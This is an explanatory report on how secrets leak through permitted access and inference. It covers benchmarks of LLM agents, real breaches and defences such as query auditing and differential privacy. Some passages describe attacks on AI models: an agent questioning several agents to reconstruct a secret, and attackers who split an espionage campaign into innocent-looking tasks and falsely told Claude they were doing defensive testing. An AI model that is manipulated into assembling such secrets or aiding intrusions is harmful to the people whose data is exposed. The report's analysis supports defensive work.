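| | Best instruction | 98.7% | 86.7% |
| Four models, reasoning on | None | 97.9% | 81.4% |
| | Best instruction | 94.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 separate cases, reasoning off | None | 98.8% | 78.4% |
| | Best instruction | 97.8% | 74.0% |
| | TOP-Align | 97.4% | 64.8% |

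Even the best results left leaks in about two-thirds of cases. In 11% of cases, the conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer, so anyone with access to that reasoning could learn something that the intended reader couldn't.

These rates don't show how often assistants leak secrets in everyday use, because every case contains a secret to leak. Some of the secrets are also minor. In one published case, the question is whether a coded marker in a document and an account record refer to the same support workflow. GPT-5.4 answered that they did. Qwen3-32B gave the same answer but also explained that the marker stood for an addressing signal in network traffic, which counted as a leak. Repeating what a code means is careless, but much less serious than deducing that someone is looking for another job. If many cases resemble this one, the benchmark largely measures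 how much unnecessary detail models include.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. With this method, software labels each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and keeps the result from people the label excludes. In the expense report, a label on the user's search history could keep any conclusion based on it from the manager. The labels would have to apply to individual details, because a label on the whole bank statement would block the expenses too.

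Labels work less well when the recipient may see every input. The analyst may see both 701 and 618, and under ordinary label rules someone cleared for two numbers is also cleared for their difference. To stop the subtraction, the company would have to list certain combinations in advance and give them a stricter label. According to the survey, information-flow control covers compositional leakage, but that seems true only when the recipient may not see at least one of the pieces.

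### Facts divided among several agents

A company could divide its data among several agents so that none holds enough to reveal a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether another agent could combine the data by questioning them. In one example, the first agent matches customer numbers to names, the second holds purchase records, and the third holds insurance claims. John, a customer with no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. Together, the agents' answers suggest that he is monitoring himself for a heart condition.

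In the formal version, each of d agents holds a separate table, D₁ to D_d, and none of the tables contains the secret s*. The attacker has some outside knowledge K and receives answers a₁ to aₜ to questions q₁ to qₜ. Compositional leakage occurs if the attacker can work out

s* = g(K, q₁, a₁, …, qₜ, aₜ)

where g is the attacker's method of combining what it knows. An agent that checks one answer sees only one of the terms. Even if it remembers its whole conversation with the attacker, it doesn't see what the other agents revealed.

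Patil and colleagues created 119 scenarios that paired sensitive conclusions with harmless ones. Reaching either kind of conclusion required answers from several agents. They gave the attacker, Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for each scenario, so the results approximate the worst case, in which the attacker already knows which agent to ask for what.

In the proposed theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and how the next answer might help them. In the proposed Collaborative Consensus Defense, the agents pool their records of questions and answers and vote on each request, and a single vote against a request blocks it. The baseline in the table is a model that reasons step by step without any special protection.

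| Defending model | Defence | Secrets protected | Harmless tasks completed | Both in the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| | Collaborative | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Baseline | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| | Collaborative | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
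| GPT-5 | Baseline | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
| | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| | Collaborative | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

The baseline protected even less than it seems. With Qwen3-32B, 31.1% of the attacks failed, but so did 31.1% of the harmless tasks, and the two rates also match for Gemini-2.5-pro. These two models apparently treated attacks and harmless tasks alike, and the attacks that failed probably did so only because of errors.

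The theory-of-mind defence lowered harmless-task completion by 12 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, 13 for Gemini-2.5-pro and only two for GPT-5. The collaborative defence seems not to lower completion compared with the baseline, but the baseline wasn't the alternative with the highest completion rate. When Qwen3-32B received a list of sensitive combinations and no other protection, it completed 76.4% of the harmless tasks, six points more than with the collaborative defence. Gemini-2.5-pro did best with both the list and a record of earlier questions, completing 73.9%, about four points more than with the collaborative defence.

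That record protected secrets only if the model could interpret it. Adding it to the list raised GPT-5's protection rate from 75.9% to 92.1%, but Gemini-2.5-pro's rose only from 33.7% to 39.1%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 35.8% to 29.8%. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem. They approved unsafe requests even though the full history was on the screen.

Some of the benefit of collaboration comes from taking several votes. Patil and colleagues also had a single agent vote several times without consulting the others, again blocking the request if any vote went against it. With Qwen3-32B, this got both halves of a pair right in 57.4% of cases, more than the collaborative defence. But it completed fewer harmless tasks, so the shared history seems to have helped the agents tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

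Both proposed defences also relied on the list of sensitive combinations. A company would have to write its own list, and might miss something that its agents could reveal together. Sharing the questions and answers creates another risk, because the pooled record combines facts that the company had deliberately kept apart. An intruder who found it would have less work than the attacker in the experiment.

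### When the user needs the conclusion

Companies want agents to connect records, for instance to find duplicate insurance claims, so blocking every combination would defeat the purpose of using them. Sometimes the user needs a conclusion that is sensitive. A finance manager preparing next year's budget for the legal department needs to know its current salary total. That total is 83, which is also Lindqvist's salary. The curious analyst could ask for it in the same words, and the agent would run the same queries.

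*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks across sessions. The paper's instructions for judging an answer separate two questions that a single leakage score combines: whether the task required the disclosure, and whether the recipient was authorised to receive it. The agent can often work out the first from the request, but the second depends on decisions that the company has to make and record somewhere the agent can check.

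The company can do this by giving the finance manager access to the legal payroll. The agent should then read the salary through the manager's own account instead of working it out by subtraction. If the manager isn't allowed to know the salary, the agent shouldn't supply it by any method. In both cases, the permission applies to knowing the salary, however the agent obtains it.

That works for salaries because the company can attach a permission to the database's salary column. Many inferences have no such column. Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe a drug that could harm a fetus, and the doctor's agent infers from a test result and a change in prescriptions that the patient may be pregnant. The doctor needs to know at once, but a billing clerk's agent with the same records shouldn't put the inference on an invoice. The hospital could write a rule about who may learn of a pregnancy, but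 the agent would have to recognise that its own conclusion fell under the rule before stating it.

TOP-Bench can't show whether a defence would handle the doctor's case, because its tasks never require the sensitive conclusion. A model that refused to draw any sensitive inference could get a perfect score. The harmless tasks in Patil and colleagues' experiment don't test this either, since their conclusions aren't sensitive. A hospital that chose a defence by its score on either test might end up with an agent that didn't tell the doctor about the pregnancy.

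The opposite problem arises when the task requires disclosing information that the recipients aren't authorised to see. A full table of department costs for every manager has to include Legal, but most managers aren't allowed to know what Lindqvist earns. No wording of the answer can satisfy both requirements, so someone has to change the task. The agent could suggest reporting Finance and Legal together as 257, which hides Lindqvist's salary from anyone who doesn't know that Finance alone costs 174.

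## What do real incidents show about extraction through ordinary access?

Real incidents show how much data people have taken through ordinary features and how long the owners took to notice. Few involved only permitted actions, because someone usually stole a password, installed banned software or opened a false account along the way. But in some of the largest thefts, the attackers used a feature that was open to any customer or employee, and used it far more often than others did.

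### Facebook's contact importer

Meta's Facebook and Instagram let users upload their phone contacts to find out which of them have accounts. One look-up helps someone find a friend, but a program can submit long lists of possible phone numbers and record the profile that each number leads to.

Arab News' *Irish watchdog fines Meta 265M euros in latest privacy case* (2022) reports that Meta said people had used these contact and search tools to scrape data, or copy it automatically. Notebookcheck reports that over 530 million users were affected. A person's name and profile may already be public, so a scraper mainly gains the link between the profile and the phone number. Military database designers protected links of this kind by storing the two facts in separate tables, but the contact importer was meant to match phone numbers to profiles.

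At 1,000 phone numbers per list, the scrapers would have needed at least 530,000 lists. An address book with 100,000 contacts or sequential numbers would have been an obvious warning sign, because it probably wouldn't belong to someone looking for friends. However, a scraper with many accounts could keep each list short and shuffle the numbers.

Facebook told regulators that it had fixed the problem by September 2019, Notebookcheck reports, but the fix couldn't recover data that scrapers had already copied. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in April 2021, after the media reported that a collated dataset was available online. The Data Protection Commission (2022) fined Meta €265 million for breaching the GDPR's requirement to build data protection into a service's design and default settings, so it placed the fault in the feature as a whole rather than in any single look-up.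 The fine was still under appeal in September 2026, according to the online tracker *Meta fined €265M over data scraping*.

### A quarter of a million diplomatic cables

Chelsea Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with a security clearance, and her job involved downloading classified reports and plotting them on maps. The State Department kept a database of diplomatic cables, the messages between Washington and its embassies, on a classified military network called SIPRNet. The network had 400,000 to 500,000 military users, according to the Defense Department's testimony to the Senate (Takai and Ferguson, 2011, *Joint Statement for the Record*). Anyone who could log in to the network could open the database. A State Department official testified at Manning's trial that nothing prevented users from downloading cables, according to an account written for Manning's support group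 (Fuller, 2013, *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables*).

According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw), Manning installed Wget, a program that downloads files automatically, in late March 2010 and used it to copy about 250,000 cables to CDs. *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that the State Department had posted some 250,000 cables to the network, so Manning copied roughly the whole collection. Opening them by hand at one a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken more than 500 working days.

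Manning also downloaded about 74,000 military email addresses from an unclassified network, a real counterpart to the intelligence agency's telephone book. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Manning gave the list to WikiLeaks, the website that published the cables.

The copying left a clear trace in the network logs. Fuller reports that they showed 149,000 transmissions between Manning's computer and the cable database in one day, or about 1.7 a second around the clock. The defence pointed out that some may have been failed attempts, and the logs had gaps, but the rate was still far faster than any analyst reads. The Defense Department later found that it had only a "limited capability" to detect anomalous behaviour on its classified networks. It learned of the leak from an outsider, Adrian Lamo, a hacker to whom Manning had described it in online chats. Lamo told the authorities on 25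 May, about two months after Manning had installed Wget.

Manning's lawyers and the court disagreed about whether the copying itself was authorised. Manning was entitled to read every cable but not to install Wget or give the cables to WikiLeaks. In 2018 the appeal court upheld a conviction for exceeding authorised access to a computer, because Manning had used Wget, which was banned and bypassed the usual web portal. The court wrote that clicking through the portal to download 75 cables by hand "would present a different issue".

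The *Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation and National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* objected that Wget can fetch only what its user could open by hand, and that the portal was meant for convenience, not to restrict access. That seems right as a description of the technology. The court's test also fits the harm poorly, since someone could have downloaded the same 75 cables by hand and leaked them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the same law more narrowly, so a court might now decide the point differently.

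After the leak, the Defense Department disabled writing to CDs and other removable media on all but about 12% of the network's computers. Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, said the State Department took the database off the network and considered replacing it with an index. Staff could have searched the subject lines and requested the cables they needed, without being able to copy the full text of every cable. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that by 2012 officials were also monitoring the network for anomalous behaviour.

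Narrower permissions would have helped less. Takai and Ferguson expected new controls to keep a financial analyst away from large amounts of intelligence data, but warned that an intelligence analyst would still need access to enormous amounts of it. The twelve-employee company has the same problem with its help-desk worker, who must be able to open any record.

### Relatives on 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe had an optional feature, DNA Relatives, that showed customers the profiles of relatives who had also joined. Each account could view up to 1,500 or 5,000 relatives, depending on the subscription, according to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the ICO, the UK privacy regulator, fined the company £2.31 million.

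Between April and September 2023, an attacker broke into customers' accounts by trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites (credential stuffing). These logins were unauthorised, but once inside, the attacker could view the profiles of the account owner's relatives just as the owner could, and copied them automatically.

The attacker opened 18,222 accounts and reached data on 6,984,430 customers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025). That was nearly half of the company's 14.9 million customers. (The ICO counts about 14,601 successful logins in a slightly shorter period, which is hard to reconcile with the larger number of accounts.)

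Each account exposed about 383 people on average, far below the limit of 1,500. If no two accounts had shared a relative, about 4,700 accounts would have been enough at 1,500 relatives each, or 1,400 at 5,000 each. The limit restricted what one customer could see but did little to protect the whole collection from someone with thousands of accounts.

The attacker got much less of the most sensitive data. In the UK, the breach affected 155,592 customers, nearly all of them through relatives' profiles or family trees. The attacker opened the health reports of 320 of those customers and the raw genetic data of two.

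#### Limits on each internet address

23andMe's rules blocked internet addresses with too much traffic, but the attacker rotated through thousands of addresses. In the first half of May, the attacker made 183,380 failed login attempts. The company traced that month's failures to 4,156 addresses, an average of about 44 failures per address, or three a day, which someone who had forgotten a password could easily produce.

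The failed logins were easier to see in figures for the whole site. Normally about 80% of login attempts succeeded, but at the height of the attack only about 70% did. The ICO concluded that 23andMe should have noticed. The attacker's logins also lacked the usual record of the page the visitor had come from, which the company discovered only when it investigated in October.

Both signals relate to the break-in, so neither would have detected a genuine customer copying profiles from their own account. Detecting that would require counting the profiles viewed, and even the attacker's count at each address might have looked normal. The attacker used about 2,000 addresses to copy DNA Relatives profiles. If those addresses collected most of the seven million profiles, each took roughly 3,000, fewer than the 5,000 relatives that some customers could view. Presumably very few customers looked at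 their whole list, so 2,000 addresses that each viewed thousands of profiles would have stood out as a group.

#### Five months of warnings

The company also had warnings that didn't require any new software.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | What 23andMe did |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 May | The attacker made 9,974 successful logins and 183,380 failed ones | Did not notice |
| 6 July | Over a million logins, mostly to one account, crashed the site | Did not begin a broader investigation |
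| 28–30 July | The attacker tried to transfer about 400 customer profiles to other accounts | Blocked transfers, reset passwords and found that an intruder had reached limited data in 19 accounts |
| 10–11 August | Someone wrote to claim they had data on over 10 million customers | Gave the message its lowest priority and dismissed it as a hoax on 18 August |
| 12–18 September | The attacker made 4,500 more successful logins | Did not notice |
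| 1 October | A Reddit user offered customer data for sale and posted a sample | Confirmed the breach on 5 October |

The Canadian regulator found that three events during the attack, "when viewed collectively", should have led the company to detect it before October. The ICO says the timing of the two July incidents and the August messages should have prompted a full investigation.

The August investigation had much the same flaw as a permission check that considers each request separately. A Reddit post had included images of the DNA Relatives profiles of the company's chief executive and her former husband. The security team thought the images looked genuine but didn't regard them as evidence of a break-in, because both people had shared their profiles and any of their genetic relatives on the site could see them. The team established that someone could have obtained those two profiles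 legitimately, but did not look into whether someone was collecting millions.

The claim of 10 million customers was exaggerated, which may have made it easier to dismiss. But the attacker resumed copying within ten days of the team closing the case and downloaded raw genetic data 84 more times from compromised accounts.

From November 2023, 23andMe required customers to give a second proof of identity when they logged in. This makes stolen passwords much less useful, but it doesn't limit what a genuine customer can copy.

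### Copying a model's abilities

People can also use ordinary access to copy what an AI model can do. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

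This concerns a model's abilities, not a dataset. The answers are useful as examples of how to solve a problem or write a program. Because there is no fixed set of records to copy, coverage can't be measured as it is for document collections. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of Claude's ability the laboratories reproduced.

Claude is meant to answer questions, and many of the individual questions may have looked ordinary. But Anthropic says the accounts broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude, so the access was unauthorised. The wider rules are less settled. Because distillation is so common, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

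The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer could reach in a few weeks of normal work. A limit low enough to stop the copying would also have blocked many paying customers. Someone examining one account might have seen a busy user, because the total showed up only across thousands of accounts. This is why some developers build monitors that work across accounts.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. This suggests that people can hide a forbidden purpose from a model by dividing up the work. However, the intrusions into the targets'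 systems were unauthorised, so the campaign isn't evidence that the attackers could have taken the data through permitted requests.

### Data thefts by AI agents

Two official warnings from 2026 concern AI agents that reached private data, but they seem to describe break-ins. In September, Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first data breach carried out with an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent scanned files, logged in, then searched for vulnerabilities and used them to alter personal data and open invoices. The agency had released few other details.

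In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI agents had accessed confidential corporate data (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns*). It emphasised that automation can speed up the exploitation of security weaknesses. That suggests a break-in, but it doesn't settle whether the agents had permission to read the data.

Neither case shows that an assistant with legitimate access has copied a collection or worked out a secret during its normal duties. The laboratory tests of data agents are better evidence that this could happen, but they can't show whether it has.

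### Why the owners found out late

Facebook's users, the State Department and 23andMe's customers all lost data through a feature that worked as designed. The designers had thought about one person finding friends, reading a cable or meeting a cousin. In the two cases with detailed official findings, the owner had records that would have revealed the problem, but nobody added them up in time. 23andMe counted traffic by IP address, but the attacker had thousands of them, and the military had logs of Manning's downloads but little ability to monitor them.

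This is easier to see in hindsight, because investigators who know that an attack took place in May can look for the statistic that changed most that month. A company that watches hundreds of such statistics will see some jump every week for harmless reasons, such as a holiday sale or a faulty app update. The fall in successful logins at 23andMe is fairly convincing because the rate was normally stable, and the million logins in one day are even more convincing. But the official findings don't show how many false alarms a monitor sensitive enough to catch the copying would have raised.

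The owners learned the full extent of the losses only because someone talked about, sold or published the data. Manning confided in Lamo, and a seller posted a sample of 23andMe's data on Reddit. The Irish inquiry began after a dataset appeared online. Someone who copies a customer file and quietly uses it at a new job would not be discovered this way.

No one can estimate from the known cases how often extraction through ordinary access happens, because no one knows what share of incidents owners discover. Ten known cases would imply about 20 in total if owners discover half of all incidents, but about 1,000 if they discover one in a hundred. The share probably also varies with the size of the theft. The known cases are also likely to be unusually large, since a regulator or a newspaper has more reason to investigate the loss of seven million profiles than of 700.

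All three data thefts were also mainly bulk extraction. An analyst who subtracts one salary total from another makes only two queries and may never record or share the result. This would cause no surge in traffic and leave no stolen file to find online, so the lack of a reconstruction among these incidents is not evidence that reconstruction is rare.

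## Which limits come with a mathematical guarantee?

An analyst who subtracts one salary total from another may leave no trace, so the company has to guard against this in advance. Two methods can do so with a mathematical guarantee. In query auditing, the system gives exact answers but refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would determine a protected value. Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers to limit how much all of them together can reveal about one person.

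### Query auditing for sums

An auditing program logs the questions it has answered and checks each new one against the log. For totals, the check is ordinary linear algebra. If x₁ to x₁₂ are the twelve salaries in the staff table, every total that the company releases gives the analyst an equation,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₂x₁₂ = d

where d is the answer and aᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The analyst can add, subtract and rescale these equations. If some combination cancels every unknown but one, the analyst has that person's salary.

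The program stores each answered question as a row of ones and zeros. When a new question arrives, it adds the new row and simplifies the rows as far as possible, as in solving simultaneous equations. If a simplified row has only one nonzero entry, the program refuses the question. The company total is a row of twelve ones, and the total without Legal is a row of eleven ones and a zero, so subtracting them leaves a single 1 in Lindqvist's column.

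This also catches longer chains of questions in which no two groups differ by one person. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, a 1989 survey by Adam and Wortmann, gives an example with four questions. The same example works on the staff table if the company relies on auditing alone and drops its minimum group size.

| Group | Total |
|---|---|
| Ivanova and Jensen | 120 |
| Farouk and Kaur | 103 |
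| Ivanova, Kaur and Lindqvist | 194 |
| Jensen, Farouk and Lindqvist | 195 |

Lindqvist is in both of the last two groups, and each of the other four people is in one. The two groups' totals add up to 389. Subtracting the first two totals leaves 166, and half of that, 83, is Lindqvist's figure. The program would answer any three of these questions and refuse the fourth.

Twelve totals that don't follow from one another would determine all twelve salaries, so the program can release at most eleven such totals. Which eleven it releases depends on who asks first. If the finance manager has already asked for the total without Legal, nobody can get the company total.

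Checking also takes much longer as a database grows. Adam and Wortmann describe audit expert, a program that Chin and Özsoyoğlu published in 1982. Its running time per question grows with the square of the number of people in the database, so each question takes roughly a trillion steps for a million people. Adam and Wortmann thought it suited small databases.

Audit expert protects only against exact disclosure, so an answer may still narrow a salary to a small range. It can also fail completely when the analyst knows which values are possible. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with yes/no values. Suppose w, x, y and z are 1 for employees who belong to a union and 0 for those who don't, and the program has released three counts:

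x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1

The program uses linear algebra, which allows fractions, so it finds many solutions, such as x = y = 0.3, z = 0.7 and w = 0.4, and classifies the answers as safe. But each value must be 1 for a union member or 0 for a non-member. The only such solution is x = y = 0 and z = w = 1, so the answers reveal that only z and w belong to the union.

Outside knowledge causes similar failures. The program would release the total for the two women in Finance, 111, and Ivanova, who is one of them, could subtract her own salary to learn the other's. An administrator could prevent this by adding a row for Ivanova's salary to Ivanova's log. This works only for facts the administrator knows she has. Adam and Wortmann also doubted that auditing could work in practice, because several users can combine their answers.

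### Refusals that reveal the answer

A refusal can disclose a value. Suppose three employees have bonuses a, b and c, and the program has answered that the highest is 9. The analyst now asks for the higher of a and b. If that is also 9, the answer reveals no individual bonus, because either a or b could be the 9 and c could be anything up to 9. If it is lower than 9, c must be 9. A program that looks up the true answer and refuses only when answering would reveal a value will refuse only in the second case, so the analyst can infer from the refusal that c is 9.

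In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, the analyst learns that three values add up to 15 and asks for the highest. The program would answer if the highest were more than 5, because the analyst couldn't tell whose it was. It refuses only if all three values are 5, so a refusal reveals all of them.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed that the program decide whether to answer a question without looking at the true answer. The program uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the analyst already has. It considers every answer that is still possible and refuses if any of them would reveal a value. The analyst could run the same check and predict the refusal, so the refusal provides no new information.

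The program has to refuse more questions as a result. Suppose it has answered that the highest salary in the company is 83, and a manager then asks for the highest salary outside Legal. One possible answer is 71, which would show that the company's only lawyer earns 83, so the program refuses. It would have to refuse even if someone in Engineering also earned 83, although the true answer would be 83 and therefore harmless.

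The linear algebra check for sums already meets this standard because it depends on who is in each group, not on the totals. Meeting it is much harder for counts of yes/no values. If a count of union members equals the size of the group, it reveals that everyone in the group is a member. Any group could produce such a count, so a program that refused whenever a possible answer could reveal a value would have to refuse even the first count. Checking the actual data would avoid most of these refusals, but the remaining refusals would again leak information.

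A later method, from *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, works out everything each refusal reveals and includes it when checking later questions. This fixes the logic, but the program must still be able to analyse the questions. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two queries isolate one person. This is a serious obstacle for data agents that write their own analysis code.

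### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives up exact answers. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one lacks a single person's record. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ is zero, differential privacy guarantees that no output is more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The δ term allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. Dwork and Roth warn that if δ is about one divided by the number of people, a method could satisfy the definition while publishing a few complete records.

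A survey technique that predates the definition illustrates it. A company asks its employees "Do you belong to a union?", and each secretly tosses a coin before answering. On tails, they tell the truth. On heads, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A member therefore says yes with probability 3/4 and a non-member with probability 1/4. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from an answer whether that employee is a member, but the company can estimate the membership rate by doubling the share of yes answers and subtracting 1/2. If 40% say yes, about 30% are members.

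To see what a value of ε means, suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that Lindqvist's record is in the database or not. With δ at zero, the answers can raise the attacker's confidence no further than this:

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Confidence rises from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 5.85 | 347 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 10 the formula alone offers little comfort.

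For counts and totals, the standard tool is the Laplace mechanism. The owner first works out the sensitivity Δ, which is the most that adding or removing one person could change the answer. For a count, Δ is 1. The system then adds random noise z with probability density

(ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|z|/Δ)

This curve peaks at zero and falls off symmetrically on both sides, and the average size of the noise is Δ/ε. Removing one person shifts the true answer by at most Δ. Because of the curve's shape, that shift changes the probability density of any output by a factor of at most e^ε.

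Suppose the company caps salaries at 100 in its calculations, so that Δ is 100, and answers each question with ε = 1. The noise added to each total then has an average size of 100. If the analyst subtracts the noisy total without Legal from the noisy company total, the result is 83 plus noise with a standard deviation of 200, which reveals almost nothing about Lindqvist. But an average error of 100 on a payroll of 701 makes the total nearly useless to the finance manager too. In a company with 12,000 employees and a payroll of about 701,000, the same noise would be roughly one part in 7,000.

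The guarantee still holds if the analyst also has a staff directory, a competitor's database or data leaked later. Dwork and Roth prove that calculations on the output can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. An attacker with outside knowledge may still infer something about Lindqvist, but only slightly more than if her record had been missing. Query auditing offers no comparable protection against facts the administrator didn't anticipate.

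### Adding up the losses

Adding noise to each answer isn't enough to protect the data, because an analyst can ask the same question 100 times and average the results. If the noise in each answer is independent, the average has only a tenth as much noise as a single answer. Differential privacy accounts for this through composition theorems, which bound the total privacy loss from many answers.

Basic composition adds up the values of ε and δ. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 cost 10 in total. Advanced composition gives a lower total for long series of answers, in return for a small extra δ′. For k answers that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the total is (ε′, kδ + δ′), where

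ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, so the total is 5.85 instead of 10.

The total privacy loss is usually well below the sum of the worst cases because the losses from different answers partly cancel. The privacy loss from one answer is the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer was with the person's record than without it. Here it can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and it is negative when noise produces an answer that was likelier without the record. All 100 losses would have to reach 0.1 for the total to reach 10, which is very unlikely. The average loss per answer is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or about 0.01, and the random variation in the total grows with the square root of k.

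In this example, advanced composition gives a lower total ε than basic composition, which adds the ε values, only from the 29th answer onward. For ten answers, the advanced total is 1.62 and the basic total is 1, and the owner may use whichever is lower. To answer 100 counts with a total of 1, the company can use ε = 0.01 for each under basic composition, which means an average error of 100. Under advanced composition it can use about 0.02 for each, which halves the error.

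Both theorems hold even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Researchers have since tightened the calculation, and OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists "optimal" composition theorems and variants of the definition that compose more cleanly. Planning the noise for many questions together can also do much better than adding noise to each answer independently, so owners who know the questions in advance have an advantage. The fundamental law of information recovery still applies in all these cases.

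### When the budget runs out

A privacy budget is the total privacy loss that the owner allows across all answers. Once it is used up, the system has to stop answering new questions from the data. This doesn't leak anything if the amount deducted for each question depends only on the chosen ε, because the analyst could have predicted the refusal.

The system can still repeat its old answers or calculate new figures from them without further privacy loss, but new answers drawn from the staff records add to the total. If the company renews a privacy budget of 1 every January and those records stay the same, the total loss over ten years could reach 10.

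Some tasks use the budget slowly. In the sparse vector technique, the system adds noise to a threshold and to each count, then reports only whether the noisy count exceeds the noisy threshold. If it stops after the first yes, the whole series uses ε of the budget, however many times the answer was no. A large employer could check every day for a year whether more than 100 people were off sick and, if the answer was always no, use only ε in total. Restarting the check after a yes would use more of the budget.

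Separate budgets for each user seem fairer because one analyst can't use up everyone else's allowance, but analysts can pool their answers to learn more than one budget allows. For example, 50 analysts might each have a budget of ε = 1 and use it all to ask how many union members there are in Legal, where the true answer is either 0 or 1. One noisy answer has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so it reveals little. The average of all 50 has a standard deviation of 0.2, which lets the analysts tell with about 99% accuracy whether Lindqvist belongs to a union. By basic composition, the group's total ε is 50. An attacker with 50 accounts could do the same.

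A shared budget prevents this, but one careless analyst, or an agent that explores the database with thousands of small queries, could use it up in a morning, so the company has to decide whose questions take priority. Even a shared budget covers only the data one company holds. Dwork and Roth give the example of Bob, whose data ends up in 10,000 uncoordinated databases. To keep his total privacy loss below 1 with near certainty, each database would have to limit its ε to about 1/801.

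### Exact records and facts that many people share

Differential privacy doesn't work for the help desk, where a worker needs the exact figure to explain to a caller why Lindqvist's pay slip says 83. It requires the screen to show nearly the same thing whether or not Lindqvist's record exists. With salaries capped at 100 and ε at 1, the noise alone would be larger than most salaries in the table. An ε large enough to make the figure useful would remove the protection.

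*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) states the condition that analysts must give up direct access to raw data. A researcher studying pay trends can work that way, but a payroll clerk cannot. Choosing better noise would not solve this problem, because the help-desk worker who needs a record may also be the person copying the table. Encryption can keep a message from an eavesdropper because the intended reader is someone else.

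The guarantee also doesn't cover secrets that many records share. Suppose the company secretly plans to close its Sales department and 200 emails discuss the plan. A system that protects each email with ε = 0.1 protects the group of 200 only with ε = 20, because the limit for a group is its size times the limit for one record. Advanced composition can't reduce this figure. At ε = 20, the largest ratio is about 485 million, which gives no protection in practice.

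This is deliberate, because statistics are supposed to reveal what many records have in common. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premium. The smoker is worse off, but their privacy hasn't been breached, for the same reason that guessing a resident's race from their neighbours' wasn't a breach in the census case.

The owner therefore has to choose the unit of protection carefully. If 30 documents mention one patient and the system protects each document with ε = 1, the limit for the patient is ε = 30. Treating the 30 documents as a single record would fix this, but emails and case notes often mention several people, so it isn't obvious whose record they belong to.

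### Private answers from documents

A chatbot's answer is text, so the system can't simply add a random number to it. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on voting. The system divides the documents into groups, and the language model proposes the next word of the answer once for each group. A noisy vote then chooses the word. One document can affect only its own group's vote, so it has limited influence on the result. To save privacy budget, the system uses the private vote only for words that need the documents, and the model writes the other words without them.

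The method works better when many documents support the same answer, which *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) also found important for a similar system. If 40 old contracts give suppliers 30 days to pay, "30" can win the vote. If one contract gives 45 days, that figure will probably lose, even when it is what the employee asked about.

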